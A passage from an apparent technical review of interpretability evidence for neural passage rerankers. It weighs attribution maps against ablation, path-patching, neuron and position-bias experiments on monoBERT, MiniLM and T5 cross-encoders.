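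The gap between −0.98 and −0.71 may also be due to passage length rather than IBA's accuracy. When all tokens are used, the index depends on the passage's length. A passage with 40 distinct tokens that shares 4 of a query's 8 has an overlap of 4/44, or 0.09, while one with 80 distinct tokens and the same four matches has an overlap of 4/84, or 0.05. Selecting 20 tokens from every pair removes most of this variation, regardless of the selection method. Jiang and colleagues do not report the correlation for 20 tokens chosen by another method.

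Deleting words gives more direct evidence. Qiao and colleagues sampled 100 MS MARCO queries, removed one random non-stopword from each candidate passage, and rescored the passage with a BERT-large cross-encoder. Most deletions hardly changed the score, but a few took it from nearly 1 to nearly 0. They inspected the influential words by hand and found that many were words from the question or close paraphrases of them, such as "macchiato" and "coffee" for the query "What is a macchiato coffee drink".

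They give no counts, so it's unclear how many influential words were exact matches. The comparison with Conv-KNRM, an older neural ranker that matches short phrases, makes the pattern more convincing. Conv-KNRM's influential words were "visible mark" for the macchiato query, and "Cosby" and "Coach Walter" for "What shows was Sinbad on". For the Sinbad query, BERT's was "Sinbad". Both models' passages came from the same collection, so the passages' wording alone can't explain why the query's own words stood out for BERT.

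*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) compares pairs of passages for the same query. A pair counts as +1 if the ranker scores the first passage higher, −1 if it scores the second higher, and 0 if the scores differ by less than the ranker's median gap between neighbouring passages in a top ten. The result is the average over all pairs, so +0.54 could mean that the ranker favoured the first passage in 77% of pairs and the second in 23%, or 60% and 6% with the rest counted as 0.

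Some of the pairs are real passages that differ in one property and match in another. They come from the 43 TREC 2019 queries. Both neural rerankers in the table are cross-encoders.

| First passage in the pair | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More occurrences of query words, same length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| More occurrences of query words, same relevance grade | +0.88 | +0.41 | +0.40 |
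| Higher relevance grade, same occurrences of query words | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.41 |

The second row is better evidence of exact matching because it compares passages with the same relevance grade. Relevant passages tend to contain more query words, so a reranker could produce a positive figure in the first row by detecting relevance without using word matches. This explanation is much weaker for the second row, but not ruled out, because the scale has only four grades and passages within a grade still differ in quality.

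MacAvaney and colleagues also edited passages and compared each one with its original. A positive figure means that the edited version scored higher.

| Edit | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole passage with the query | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.67 |
| Append words that a model predicts users will search for | +0.33 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| Append a sentence from a non-relevant passage | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 |

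BERT scored a bare copy of the query above at least 96% of the passages that assessors had judged relevant, even though the copy answers nothing. This is the clearest evidence that a BERT reranker gives higher scores for matching words, and it doesn't rely on an attribution map. The effect varies by reranker. T5 was much less susceptible, with +0.27 on relevant passages.

BERT and T5 do not simply count the words a passage shares with the query. The appended search words usually lowered both rerankers' scores, even though they raised the BM25 score and so often included query words. Matches may raise the rerankers' scores only when they occur in running text, or they may count for less at the end of a passage.

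The last edit, adding an irrelevant sentence, seems to point the other way, because it raised the two rerankers' scores more often than it lowered them. Some of the added sentences must have contained query words, since BM25 scores rose slightly more often than they fell on non-relevant passages, and adding text without query words can only lower a BM25 score. On relevant passages, though, BM25 scores fell more often than they rose (−0.18) while BERT's rose more often than they fell (+0.13), so extra matches probably don't explain all of the effect. Greater length doesn't explain it either, since BERT showed almost no preference for longer passages when the relevance grade was the same.

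### Related words

For a query about the pH of water, IBA highlights "acid" and "neutral", which suggests that monoBERT uses words related to the query. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the query is whether a mortgage and a deed of trust are the same document. IBA highlights "same document" in the query and, in the passage, the "or" in "mortgage or deed of trust" along with the nouns on either side. The "or" would be subtle evidence, because it suggests that the two documents are alternatives.

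Jiang and colleagues also looked at queries that monoBERT gets right and BM25 gets wrong. For "what is the goal for the child with a cognitive impairment", BM25's top passage is a repetitive definition of cognitive impairment, while monoBERT's top passage states the goal. They attribute monoBERT's choice to more contextual relevance, but its passage also contains "goal" twice, and the definition doesn't contain it. A reranker could choose correctly by exact matching alone if it gave "goal" more weight than the repetitions of "cognitive impairment".

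Over all the queries of this kind, the passages that monoBERT ranked first had slightly less overlap with the query than BM25's choices, with an average Jaccard index of 0.062 against 0.074. Something other than the amount of shared vocabulary must therefore have decided many of these cases. To find out whether it was similarity of meaning, Jiang and colleagues encoded the queries and the top passages with three separate models and computed the cosine similarity between them:

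| Encoder | Query and BM25's top passage | Query and monoBERT's top passage |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.540 | 0.483 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on entailment | 0.578 | 0.563 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on paraphrases | 0.593 | 0.731 |

Only the third encoder puts monoBERT's choices closer to the query, and its training data included MS MARCO, so Jiang and colleagues don't count this result as support. They still think monoBERT has learned a deeper kind of relevance, but say that a vaguely defined semantic similarity can't measure it.

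The matched pairs in *ABNIRML* show that rerankers use more than word counts. When two passages contain each query word equally often, BM25 barely distinguishes the more relevant one, while BERT and T5 tend to score it higher (+0.34 and +0.41). This difference could come from related words, word order or how close together the matches are.

There is little independent evidence that rerankers rely on related words. Qiao and colleagues mention close paraphrases among the influential words, but the BERT words they list are all exact matches. None of these studies replaced the highlighted related words with unrelated ones. In the passage on acidity, one could change "neutral" to "famous" and "acid" to "sugar", keep "water" and "ph", and rescore the passage. A large drop in the score would show that the words themselves matter. If the score hardly changed, the highlight on "neutral" probably came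 from the surrounding words.

### Stopwords and word order

By integrated gradients, the commonest tokens matter little to BERT, and Qiao and colleagues' deletion of stopwords pointed the same way.

MacAvaney and colleagues got a different result when they removed both stopwords and punctuation. With BERT, the edit lowered the scores of relevant passages more often than it raised them (−0.26) and raised the scores of non-relevant passages more often than it lowered them (+0.34), which should make a ranking worse. With T5, it lowered the scores of most passages, both relevant and non-relevant (−0.83 overall). The BERT results may differ between the studies because of the punctuation, the smaller BERT-base model, or the earlier study's small sample of 100 queries. Given the size of the T5 effect, stopwords can't be assumed to be irrelevant to cross-encoders in general.

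Word order matters even more to BERT. Shuffling all the words of a passage gave −0.38 for BERT and −0.72 for T5, and on relevant passages the figures were −0.66 and −0.85. Attribution maps can't show this dependence because they give each token a single number, while the loss comes from how the words are arranged.

### The start of the passage

Jiang and colleagues applied IBA after each of the 24 layers to 1,000 queries, each paired with a passage marked relevant. They counted how often each passage position appeared among the 20 most important tokens. The first 20 or so positions appeared far more often than later ones.

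But raw counts favour early positions even if the attributions are random, because every passage has a tenth token and many have no seventy-fifth. Suppose half of the 1,000 passages have 50 tokens and half have 100, and someone picks 20 tokens at random from each. The tenth position then gets about 500 × 0.4 + 500 × 0.2 = 300 selections, and the seventy-fifth gets about 500 × 0.2 = 100. Dividing each count by the number of passages long enough to have that position would remove this bias, but Jiang and colleagues plot the raw counts.

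The same problem affects their next step. After they reordered the sentences, later positions appeared more often, but the start still dominated. They take this to mean that monoBERT favours the start whatever text is there. But the start would also dominate if the counts mostly reflected passage length, which reordering doesn't change. The shift towards later positions does suggest that the attributions partly followed the moved words.

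Important tokens also appeared earlier in higher-ranked passages. The correlation between rank and the tokens' average position was 0.78 after averaging over queries. By the same rough calculation, this corresponds to only about 0.12 within a single query.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the preference leads to errors. They compared relevant passages with the irrelevant ones that monoBERT had ranked above them. They scored each occurrence of a query word as 1 divided by its position, so earlier matches score higher, and averaged these scores within each passage. In 63.8% of cases, the average score of the wrongly ranked passages exceeded the relevant passage's score, with means of 0.129 and 0.103, which is at most a modest tendency. The highest score among the wrongly ranked passages exceeded the relevant passage's score in 86.2% of cases, but this figure is misleading because the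 highest of several scores will usually exceed a single one by chance. With six wrongly ranked passages that were no different from the relevant one, this would happen 6 times out of 7, or 86% of the time.

The sentence-order experiment has a clearer outcome. It measures the rankings for the 105 queries and doesn't depend on IBA.

| Order of sentences | MRR@10 | Queries with a relevant passage first | Recall at 50 |
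|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.403 | 29 | 0.817 |
| First two swapped | 0.352 | 23 | 0.813 |
| Random | 0.332 | 21 | 0.803 |
| Reversed | 0.321 | 19 | 0.803 |

(The counts in the third column are calculated from the study's reported shares of the 105 queries.) Reversing the sentences lowered MRR@10 by 20% but hardly affected how many relevant passages stayed in the top 50. In the third column, the random and reversed orders differ by only two queries, so the evidence that all three edits do harm is stronger than the evidence for their ranking.

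In *ABNIRML*, shuffling sentences also lowered scores more often than it raised them (−0.13 for BERT and −0.16 for T5), but the effect was much smaller than that of shuffling words. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that the rerankers may favour answers near the start, or may respond to the order in which a text develops its subject. Moving a sentence changes both its position and the order of the text, and it can also put a phrase such as "this level" before the thing it refers to.

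### Where MS MARCO's answers lie

Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) largely separated these explanations in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*. They first located the answers in the training passages of two collections, MS MARCO and SQuAD. The answers cluster near the start of the passage in MS MARCO but are spread almost evenly in SQuAD, whose questions annotators wrote about given Wikipedia paragraphs.

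They then cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts, which spreads the answers over the whole passage and breaks the text at only one point. They trained a cross-encoder based on a six-layer version of BERT on either the original or the rotated passages and tested it on both. The table gives MRR@10.

| Collection and training text | Original test passages | Rotated test passages |
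|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, original | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| MS MARCO, rotated | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| SQuAD, original | 0.892 | 0.884 |
| SQuAD, rotated | 0.894 | 0.885 |

The reranker trained on ordinary MS MARCO passages lost about 10% on rotated ones, while the one trained on rotated passages lost almost nothing. This comparison alone doesn't prove that position was the cause, because training on rotated text may also have taught the second model to cope with the break. The SQuAD result removes most of that doubt. A reranker that had never seen a rotated passage lost only 1% when its training answers were evenly spread, so the break itself seems to do little harm. But SQuAD is an easier collection, and scores near 0.9 leave less room for the break to matter.

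MonoBERT's reliance on the start of passages therefore appears to be learned largely from MS MARCO. It is useful on that collection, since the ordinary reranker beat the one trained on rotated text by 0.015 on the original test passages. An attribution map that marks the start of a passage may be faithful to a reranker trained on the original MS MARCO text, even if the same reliance would be a fault on other collections.

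The clustering may come from how people labelled the data. MS MARCO's annotators saw about ten passages for each question, and Hofstätter and colleagues suspect the annotators favoured passages with an early answer. They cite an annotation study, *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020), in which people who saw one query and one passage at a time marked answers evenly across the passage. The same study found relevant text more often in the earlier parts of whole web documents, though the skew was not very strong.

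Training has a similar effect when documents are long. Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, found that 86% of relevant MS MARCO passages begin within the first 477 tokens of their documents, which average about 1,400 tokens. They built a test collection in which the relevant passage never starts before token 512. Many cross-encoders trained on ordinary documents did poorly on it, and some did no better than chance. After further training on the new collection, several of them did 13% to 28% better than a simple method that scores each chunk separately and keeps the highest score. Evidently, these models could use text late in a document after suitable training.

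### Position in newer rerankers

Newer rerankers seem to have lost most of this tendency. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) leaves the passages intact and groups the questions by where their answers appear. One set uses SQuAD's paragraphs, and the other uses web passages of 500 to 1,024 words, with questions that a language model wrote about the beginning, middle or end. The table gives nDCG@10 for the questions with the earliest and latest answers in each set. The first three rows are rerankers. The fourth is a model that compares one vector per text, and ColBERTv2 is a later version of ColBERT.

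| Model | SQuAD, answer in first 100 characters | SQuAD, answer after 500 | Web, beginning | Web, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| gte-multilingual-reranker-base | 0.907 | 0.920 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.852 | 0.711 | 0.861 | 0.821 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.887 | 0.643 |
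| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.896 | 0.888 |

The study attributes the rerankers' stability to attention between query and passage, which lets them find relevant text anywhere in the passage. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hofstätter and colleagues' cross-encoder has the same kind of attention and still lost 10%. Broader training data is a likelier cause, though the study doesn't test this. The rerankers' scores are also so high that a mild preference for answers near the start might not show, since a passage with a late answer can lose some of its score and still outrank weak competitors.

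Studies of retrievers that encode the query and the passage separately support the view that training contributes to position bias. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that moving the same evidence sentence later in a document lowered the scores of all the retrievers it tested. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned retrievers on data with the evidence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. When it then moved the evidence through a document, similarity to the query peaked near where the evidence had been during training. Training on evenly spread evidence made similarity vary less with position. These studies don't include a comparable experiment on a current reranker.

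Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten such retrievers in *PosIR*, controlling for document length. Most favoured the beginning of a document, and one favoured the end. The benchmark's construction also gives a little evidence about rerankers, although it doesn't evaluate them. Zeng and colleagues kept a question only if deleting the sentence or phrase that answers it lowered the document's score under two recent rerankers. The answers to the remaining questions were spread broadly over the documents, which would be surprising if those rerankers ignored late text.

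"Position bias" can also refer to a passage's position in the list of candidates. Some rerankers built on large language models read the whole list at once, and *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) shows that several of them do worse when the relevant passage comes late. MonoBERT can't have this problem because it reads one passage at a time.

### Names in a T5 evaluator

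Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that names can raise or lower a relevance score. The scores came from an evaluator that checks retrieved documents before a language model answers from them. The evaluator is a T5 model that reads a question and a document together, as a cross-encoder does, and returns a score between −1 and 1. Yalavarthi explained these scores with Shapley values, estimated by masking tokens.

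For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" and Feilden's Wikipedia article, "Henry" in the question got +0.150 and "occupation" got +0.109. With a document about mitochondria, "Henry" got −0.280. The change of sign makes sense because the question could be about almost anyone without the name, and adding it makes the mismatch with the document clearer. IBA's maps are unsigned, so they couldn't have shown this difference.

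When the query "Who directed Titanic?" was paired with a document that answers it correctly, the token "Titan" (the first piece of the title) received an attribution score of −0.459. Yalavarthi suggests that film titles were rare in the evaluator's training data, and concludes that the evaluator mainly matches names rather than assessing relevance.

That is a broad conclusion from nine examples, three for each of the evaluator's possible decisions, and Yalavarthi describes them as case studies that need a larger sample. Yalavarthi did not test the conclusion by editing the text, for example by replacing "Henry Feilden" with another name in the document only, then in both the question and the document. An evaluator that mainly matches names should lower its score sharply after the first change and hardly at all after the second.

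The system's errors are consistent with the conclusion but don't prove it. On 40 questions about people's religion, the evaluator most often accepted the retrieved documents, yet the system answered only 5% correctly. Documents about the right person that don't mention religion would produce this result, but so could mistakes by the language model that writes the answers.

### Findings with support beyond attribution

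Reliance on exact matches has the strongest independent support, from experiments that delete single words, compare matched pairs, or replace the passage with the query. The preference for the start of the passage is well supported for cross-encoders trained on ordinary MS MARCO passages, but the 2025 results are evidence against extending it to current rerankers. Evidence for the roles of particular related words and of names still comes almost entirely from attribution maps.

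Even the supported findings are weak evidence that a given map is faithful, because a program that only coloured the opening of the passage and the words it shares with the query would produce maps consistent with both findings. Showing that IBA does better would require finding passages in which the reranker ignores a shared word or depends on a late one, and checking whether the map changes accordingly.

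## Comparing token scores with the model's internal computation

A map of highlighted words implies that the evidence for the score passed through those positions in the network. Researchers can check this by changing the network while it runs, for example by blocking the information that one group of tokens passes to another, or by replacing one attention head's output with its output on a different text. These experiments test heads, neurons and whole parts of the input, so they can't confirm a map word by word. But they show which routes the evidence takes, and a faithful map has to be consistent with them.

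### [CLS] and [SEP] from layer to layer

Jiang and colleagues also used IBA to track the attributions of the special tokens across 24 layers, rescaling them so that layers could be compared. [CLS]'s attribution falls from layer 1 to layer 7, fluctuates until layer 16, and then rises to layer 24, where it is the highest of all tokens. [SEP]'s attribution rises unevenly until layer 16 and then drops. The first [SEP] scores slightly higher than the second, perhaps because it marks the boundary between query and passage.

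The architecture determines where the [CLS] curve ends, because after layer 24 the score depends only on [CLS]. The finding is how late the curve starts to climb, which shows when the contents of [CLS] become hard to replace. [CLS] may already hold evidence before layer 16, but if noise replaces its vector after layer 12, the remaining layers can collect the same evidence again from the other tokens. IBA can therefore replace the vector there with little effect on the score.

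The [SEP] curve is ambiguous for a different reason. Many heads attend to [SEP] when no other token is useful. Replacing its vector with noise would feed noise to all of those heads, so the mask may have to preserve [SEP]'s vector even if it carries no evidence about relevance. IBA would count the preserved information the same way whether or not it was evidence about relevance.

Vast and colleagues (2026) examined [CLS] without IBA by applying the model's final classification step to the [CLS] vector after every layer. In the BERT-large version of monoBERT, relevant and irrelevant passages got nearly the same probability up to layer 18 (they number layers from 0), which is consistent with the late rise seen with IBA. In MiniLM, a much smaller cross-encoder with 12 layers, the probabilities separated after layer 7, and in a BERT-base version of monoBERT they separated around layer 3. The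 classification step was trained only on the last layer, so this method can miss evidence that earlier layers store in another form.

### Blocking attention between parts of the input

An ablation blocks the transfer of information between tokens and measures how much worse the ranking gets. In their 2020 analysis of monoBERT, Zhan and colleagues set certain attention weights to zero so that, for example, query tokens received nothing from the passage. Vast and colleagues summarise the results as showing that passing information from the passage to the query is important, that the value of passing it the other way is doubtful, and that [SEP] plays a limited role. Zhan and colleagues proposed that monoBERT first processes the query and the passage separately, then exchanges information between them, and finally combines the results.

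Vast and colleagues repeated the ablations on three cross-encoders, starting each block at the first layer and extending it one layer at a time.

| Blocked transfers | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Everything [CLS] receives from any token | No clear loss until the block reaches the last few layers, then a random order |
| Everything passage tokens receive from the passage | Loss from around the middle layers, but still far better than random with all layers blocked |
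| All transfers within and between query and passage | Random order on MS MARCO queries with all layers blocked; both monoBERT models keep some of their performance on other collections |

The first row supports the late climb of [CLS] without using IBA. It also helps explain the BERT-base model, whose [CLS] vector already separates relevant from irrelevant passages around layer 3. Blocking [CLS] in the early layers does little harm because it can still receive the evidence in later layers.

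The second row modestly supports maps that score each word separately, because passage words keep much of their value even when they can't exchange information directly. They may still exchange some information through the query tokens.

Vast and colleagues disagree with Zhan and colleagues about the first stage, having found that the query and the passage exchange information from the early layers on, while each text builds up its own context. A highlight on "neutral" at layer 16 could therefore reflect the "ph" in the query as well as the neighbouring words.

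### A semantic version of BM25 in MiniLM

Ablating whole groups of tokens shows which routes through the model matter, but not what information passes along them. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) used path patching to investigate this in a MiniLM cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They took 10,000 query–passage pairs and added one more query word to the end of each passage. In their example, "Quebec is a small city in Canada." becomes "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Quebec."

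To find out how the extra word affects the score, path patching runs the model four times:

1. Run it on the original text and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the edited text and store the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original text, but give one head (the sender) its output from the edited text. Hold the other components at their original values and record what a later component (the receiver) now computes.
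4. Run it on the original text with the receiver's recorded value and measure the change in the score.

Holding everything else fixed isolates the direct path from sender to receiver. The search starts with the score as the receiver and finds the heads that directly affect it. It then repeats the process with those heads as the receivers, working back towards the input.

Four heads in layer 10 had the largest direct effects, each raising the ranking score by more than 30%. In these heads, [CLS] attends to the query tokens. Lu and colleagues compared the attention each query token received with the token's rarity, measured by the inverse document frequency (IDF) term in BM25.

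| Head in layer 10 | Correlation of attention with rarity | Average rarity of the tokens it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.878 | 2.704 |
| 4 | 0.780 | 2.171 |
| 7 | 0.798 | 1.983 |
| 10 | 0.206 | 1.457 |

Three of the heads favour rarer query words, and head 10 mostly covers the common ones. They receive part of their input from two heads in layers 8 and 9, which spread information about the rarest query words among all the query tokens.

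Attention heads in the early layers match query words to passage words. They respond most strongly to identical tokens and more weakly to similar ones, which gives a "soft" count of how often a query word occurs. Lu and colleagues report that these heads also reproduce BM25's diminishing returns for repetition and its discount for long passages. One dominant component of the embedding matrix, the table of starting vectors for all tokens, tracks how rare each term is, and changing that component changes how much a term counts.

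Lu and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the model's scores as a linear combination of these quantities. According to Vast and colleagues, the reconstruction has a correlation of 0.80 with the model's output. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the reconstruction accounts for about 64% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance may come from the small networks between the attention steps, which Lu and colleagues did not analyse. Some may also come from word order, since a sum of matches has no obvious way to represent it and shuffling a passage lowered the scores of both cross-encoders in *ABNIRML*.

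When Lu and colleagues added a similar word, such as "Toronto", instead of the query word, the same four heads passed on the effect. The importance of the heads in the two experiments correlated at 0.9996. This is better evidence than an attribution map that a cross-encoder can use related words. However, they had chosen each similar word from 20 candidates because it was closest to the original in the cross-encoder's embeddings, so it is less surprising that the model treats it like the original. "Neutral" may be much further from "ph". Adding a single word after the last sentence also makes the text unnatural, much like the appended search words in *ABNIRML* that usually lowered the rerankers' scores.

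If MiniLM works as Lu and colleagues describe, a faithful map of its input should give larger attributions to matches on rarer words, so "alkaline" should score above "water". An IBA map from a late layer should instead highlight the query and leave the passage pale, because the evidence from the passage has moved to the query tokens by layer 10. That map would correctly show where the evidence is at that layer but would mislead readers about where it came from. Running IBA after every layer of MiniLM would test this prediction.

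### Neurons for relevance and irrelevance

Vast and colleagues (2024) applied integrated gradients to individual neurons in the BERT-large version of monoBERT. A neuron here is one number in the output of a layer's linear steps. Its score measures how much of the change in the model's output passes through that neuron as the input changes from fully padded to the real one. They summed each neuron's score over all tokens, so the result shows which parts of the network matter but not which words.

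The neurons' importance scores were averaged over many query–passage pairs from MS MARCO and seven other collections, separately for pairs that monoBERT correctly classified as relevant and pairs it correctly classified as not relevant. The most important neurons for the two labels hardly overlapped.

They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and reranked the passages. The table shows the percentage loss in nDCG@10 when the neurons were chosen on MS MARCO. A negative loss is an improvement. LoTTE is a benchmark of five collections on subjects such as science and writing.

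| Neurons set to zero | MS MARCO, top 0.1% | LoTTE, top 0.1% | MS MARCO, top 1% | LoTTE, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important for "relevant" | 4.9 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Important for "not relevant" | 42.9 | 35.6 | 52.1 | 48.4 |
| Highest average over both labels | 29.3 | 18.0 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Random, from the same layers | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The top 0.1% is about 200 neurons. Removing those that score highest for "not relevant" lowers ranking quality on MS MARCO by over 40%, while removing as many random neurons barely changes it. This is strong evidence that gradient scores can find parts of monoBERT on which the ranking depends. However, important neurons may normally have large values, and setting those to zero disturbs the later layers more, which could explain some of the drop.

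The "not relevant" neurons had the largest effect. An IBA map fitted to the label "relevant" tends to hide words like "ostrich", so it may leave out the kind of evidence that matters most for the ranking. However, the experiment doesn't show what activates these neurons, which could be words like "ostrich" or the absence of matching words.

The location of the important neurons also depends on the neutral input. With [PAD], they were concentrated in the last two layers, with a smaller peak in the middle of the network. Using zero vectors instead strengthened the middle peak and weakened the one in the last two layers.

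### Gradients and attention masks on three rerankers

These findings come from a single model and a single method, so they may not generalise. In 2026, Vast and colleagues compared three cross-encoders on the TREC Deep Learning queries from 2019 to 2022, which use MS MARCO passages, and on six other collections of biomedical, financial, news and encyclopaedia texts. The rerankers performed about equally well, with an average nDCG@10 of 0.52 or 0.53, compared with 0.41 for BM25.

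They computed gradient scores for attention heads and the neurons of the small networks, using groups of one query, one relevant passage and one irrelevant passage. For each group, they explained the sigmoid of the logit margin between the two passages, then averaged the scores over many groups.

Their second method is a variant of the information bottleneck that masks attention. They divided the input into [CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the passage and the second [SEP]. Information can flow from each of these five parts to each part, including itself, which gives 25 directions in every head. Each direction gets a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention in that direction. Training minimises

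$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}_\mu\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{heads, directions}}\sigma(\alpha)$$

where **z** and **z**<sub>μ</sub> are the reranker's scores without and with the mask, and the second term penalises open directions. Afterwards, Vast and colleagues rounded each weight to open or closed.

Unlike IBA, this method learns one mask for all inputs, adds no noise to the token vectors, and doesn't measure information in nats. It is also trained to reproduce the reranker's own score rather than the label, so training favors keeping evidence against relevance.

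The table gives nDCG@10 before and after masking.

| Queries | MiniLM | monoBERT-base | monoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| TREC 2020 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.68, 0.66 |
| TREC 2021 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.64, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.61 |
| TREC 2022 | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| NFCorpus | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| FiQA | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.32 |
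| TREC-Covid | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Robust04 | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.44 |
| Natural Questions | 0.36, 0.33 | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.35, 0.34 |
| BioASQ | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.45 |

None of the 30 differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish Vast and colleagues' conclusion that the masks do no harm to the flow of relevance information. The table has 22 losses, 7 ties and one gain, with losses in all 12 TREC results, whereas a harmless mask should produce gains about as often as losses.

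The TREC 2019 set has only 43 queries. If the change per query had a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error would be 0.015, and the test would miss a true loss of 0.03 about half the time. On Natural Questions, with 1,000 queries, a fall from 0.36 to 0.33 should usually be significant. Even allowing for rounding, it would not be significant only if the change per query had a standard deviation of at least 0.3, which seems high for two versions of the same model. The test may not have compared the two versions query by query.

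The losses are small. On TREC 2019, MiniLM loses about 13% of its lead over BM25, although the mask closes 91% of the directions. But a similar nDCG@10 doesn't guarantee a similar score for each passage, and a word map explains the score of a single passage.

### Where the methods agree

Vast and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest gradient scores in each model and checked them against the masks and the attention patterns.

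| | MiniLM | monoBERT-base | monoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 million | 110 million | 340 million |
| Layers, heads per layer | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 24, 16 |
| Share of directions the mask keeps | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| Top ten heads in which the mask keeps a query–passage transfer | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Top ten heads whose attention patterns stand out | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The apparently strong agreement between gradients and masks is hard to judge without a base rate. An average MiniLM head keeps just over two of its 25 directions. If these were random, a transfer from query to passage or back would survive in about 17% of heads. But the masks keep directions between and within the two texts more often than others, so the real rate must be higher, perhaps much higher. The counts would be easier to interpret if they were reported with the share of all heads in which such a transfer survives.

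The comparison with path patching is more convincing. Eight of MiniLM's ten highest-scoring heads are among the matching heads Lu and colleagues identified. The two methods are unlikely to share errors, because path patching traces the effect of an added word while the other method follows gradients from a padded text. Both support the claim that matching is central to how MiniLM ranks passages.

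Vast and colleagues studied what the heads match by comparing relevant and irrelevant passages. For each passage, they measured the highest attention that each query token gives to any passage token, and the reverse. Some heads concentrate on identical tokens when the passage is relevant, while others, usually in later layers, concentrate on different tokens. Vast and colleagues call the second kind semantic matching, but their definition also covers different forms of the same word, such as "acid" and "acids", so it probably overstates how much of the matching is semantic.

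They also looked for an explanation in the heads' weights. Before the softmax, the attention between a query token with content **x** and a passage token with content **y** depends on **x**ᵀ*W***y**, where the matrix *W* combines the head's learned query and key weights. If *W* were a positive multiple of the identity matrix, this product would be large whenever the two tokens had similar vectors. Most of the matching heads have a *W* that tends towards this form and also favours attention to the other text over attention within the same text. The explanation is incomplete because some matching heads do not have such a *W*.

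Two of the matching heads in monoBERT-large, one in layer 11 and one in layer 15, respond much more to relevant passages than to randomly chosen ones. When the irrelevant passages come from BM25 and share words with the query, these heads no longer stand out. They seem to respond to shared words whether or not the passage answers the query. A word map that highlights those words may be faithful to both passages' scores without showing why one outranks the other.

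The location of the important components also varies between collections. In both monoBERT models, almost no neurons rank in the top 1% across all the collections outside MS MARCO, whereas MiniLM's top neurons are largely the same across collections. This is another reason to expect IBA's best layer to depend on the collection. The models also differ in training loss and in the irrelevant passages used for training, so the comparison can't show whether MiniLM's consistency comes from its size or its pre-training. Vast and colleagues studied only BERT-based encoders and left newer ones such as ModernBERT to future work.

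### Conflicting evidence about [SEP]

The gradient scores for monoBERT give high importance to transfers towards [SEP] but not to the later processing there, which is why Vast and colleagues think that [SEP] merely absorbs attention. The high-scoring transfers include those from the query to the first [SEP], on average over the collections outside MS MARCO. The ablations also suggest that these transfers are unimportant. When Vast and colleagues blocked all transfers within and between the query and passage, [SEP] could still receive information from both texts and pass evidence to [CLS], but the passage rankings for MS MARCO queries became random.

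The idea that [SEP] absorbs attention explains why other tokens attend to it, but the gradients highlighted the information [SEP] receives from the query. Absorbing attention can explain that result only if this information changes how much attention [SEP] attracts later, which the study doesn't test.

Most published word maps hide this problem by leaving out the special tokens. If the query word "water" affects how much attention [SEP] receives, deleting "water" may change the score even when the word supplies no evidence about the passage. A map that highlights "water" would correctly show the word's influence, but a reader would probably think the word matched something in the passage.

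### An ablation that leaks

In the most surprising ablation, [CLS] could attend only to itself in every layer of MiniLM, so it received no information from other tokens. The reranker still kept about 80% of its nDCG@10, whereas ordering the passages randomly would give roughly a third of the original score.

In their discussion of limitations, Vast and colleagues attribute this to a leak. They set attention weights to zero after the softmax has already divided attention among the tokens. If [CLS] gives itself a weight of 0.6 with one passage and 0.2 with another, those weights stay the same after the other tokens are blocked, so the [CLS] vector still changes by different amounts for the two passages. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, the text can affect the score through 144 such weights. Blocking the tokens before the softmax would set all these weights to 1 and give every passage the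 same score.

Zhan and colleagues used the same kind of ablation, so their results may also understate the importance of the transfers they blocked. Vast and colleagues expect the leak to be smaller when several tokens remain open. The learned masks also appear to multiply the attention weights after the softmax, so tokens in the 91% of directions that MiniLM's mask closes may still influence the remaining attention.

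The leak shows that a word can affect the score without passing on any of its content, by drawing attention away from another token. A tracing method such as GlobEnc, which measures the vectors that tokens contribute to one another, could miss this effect. Gradients and deletion tests can detect it, but they don't show whether a word highlighted on the map supplied evidence or only redirected attention.

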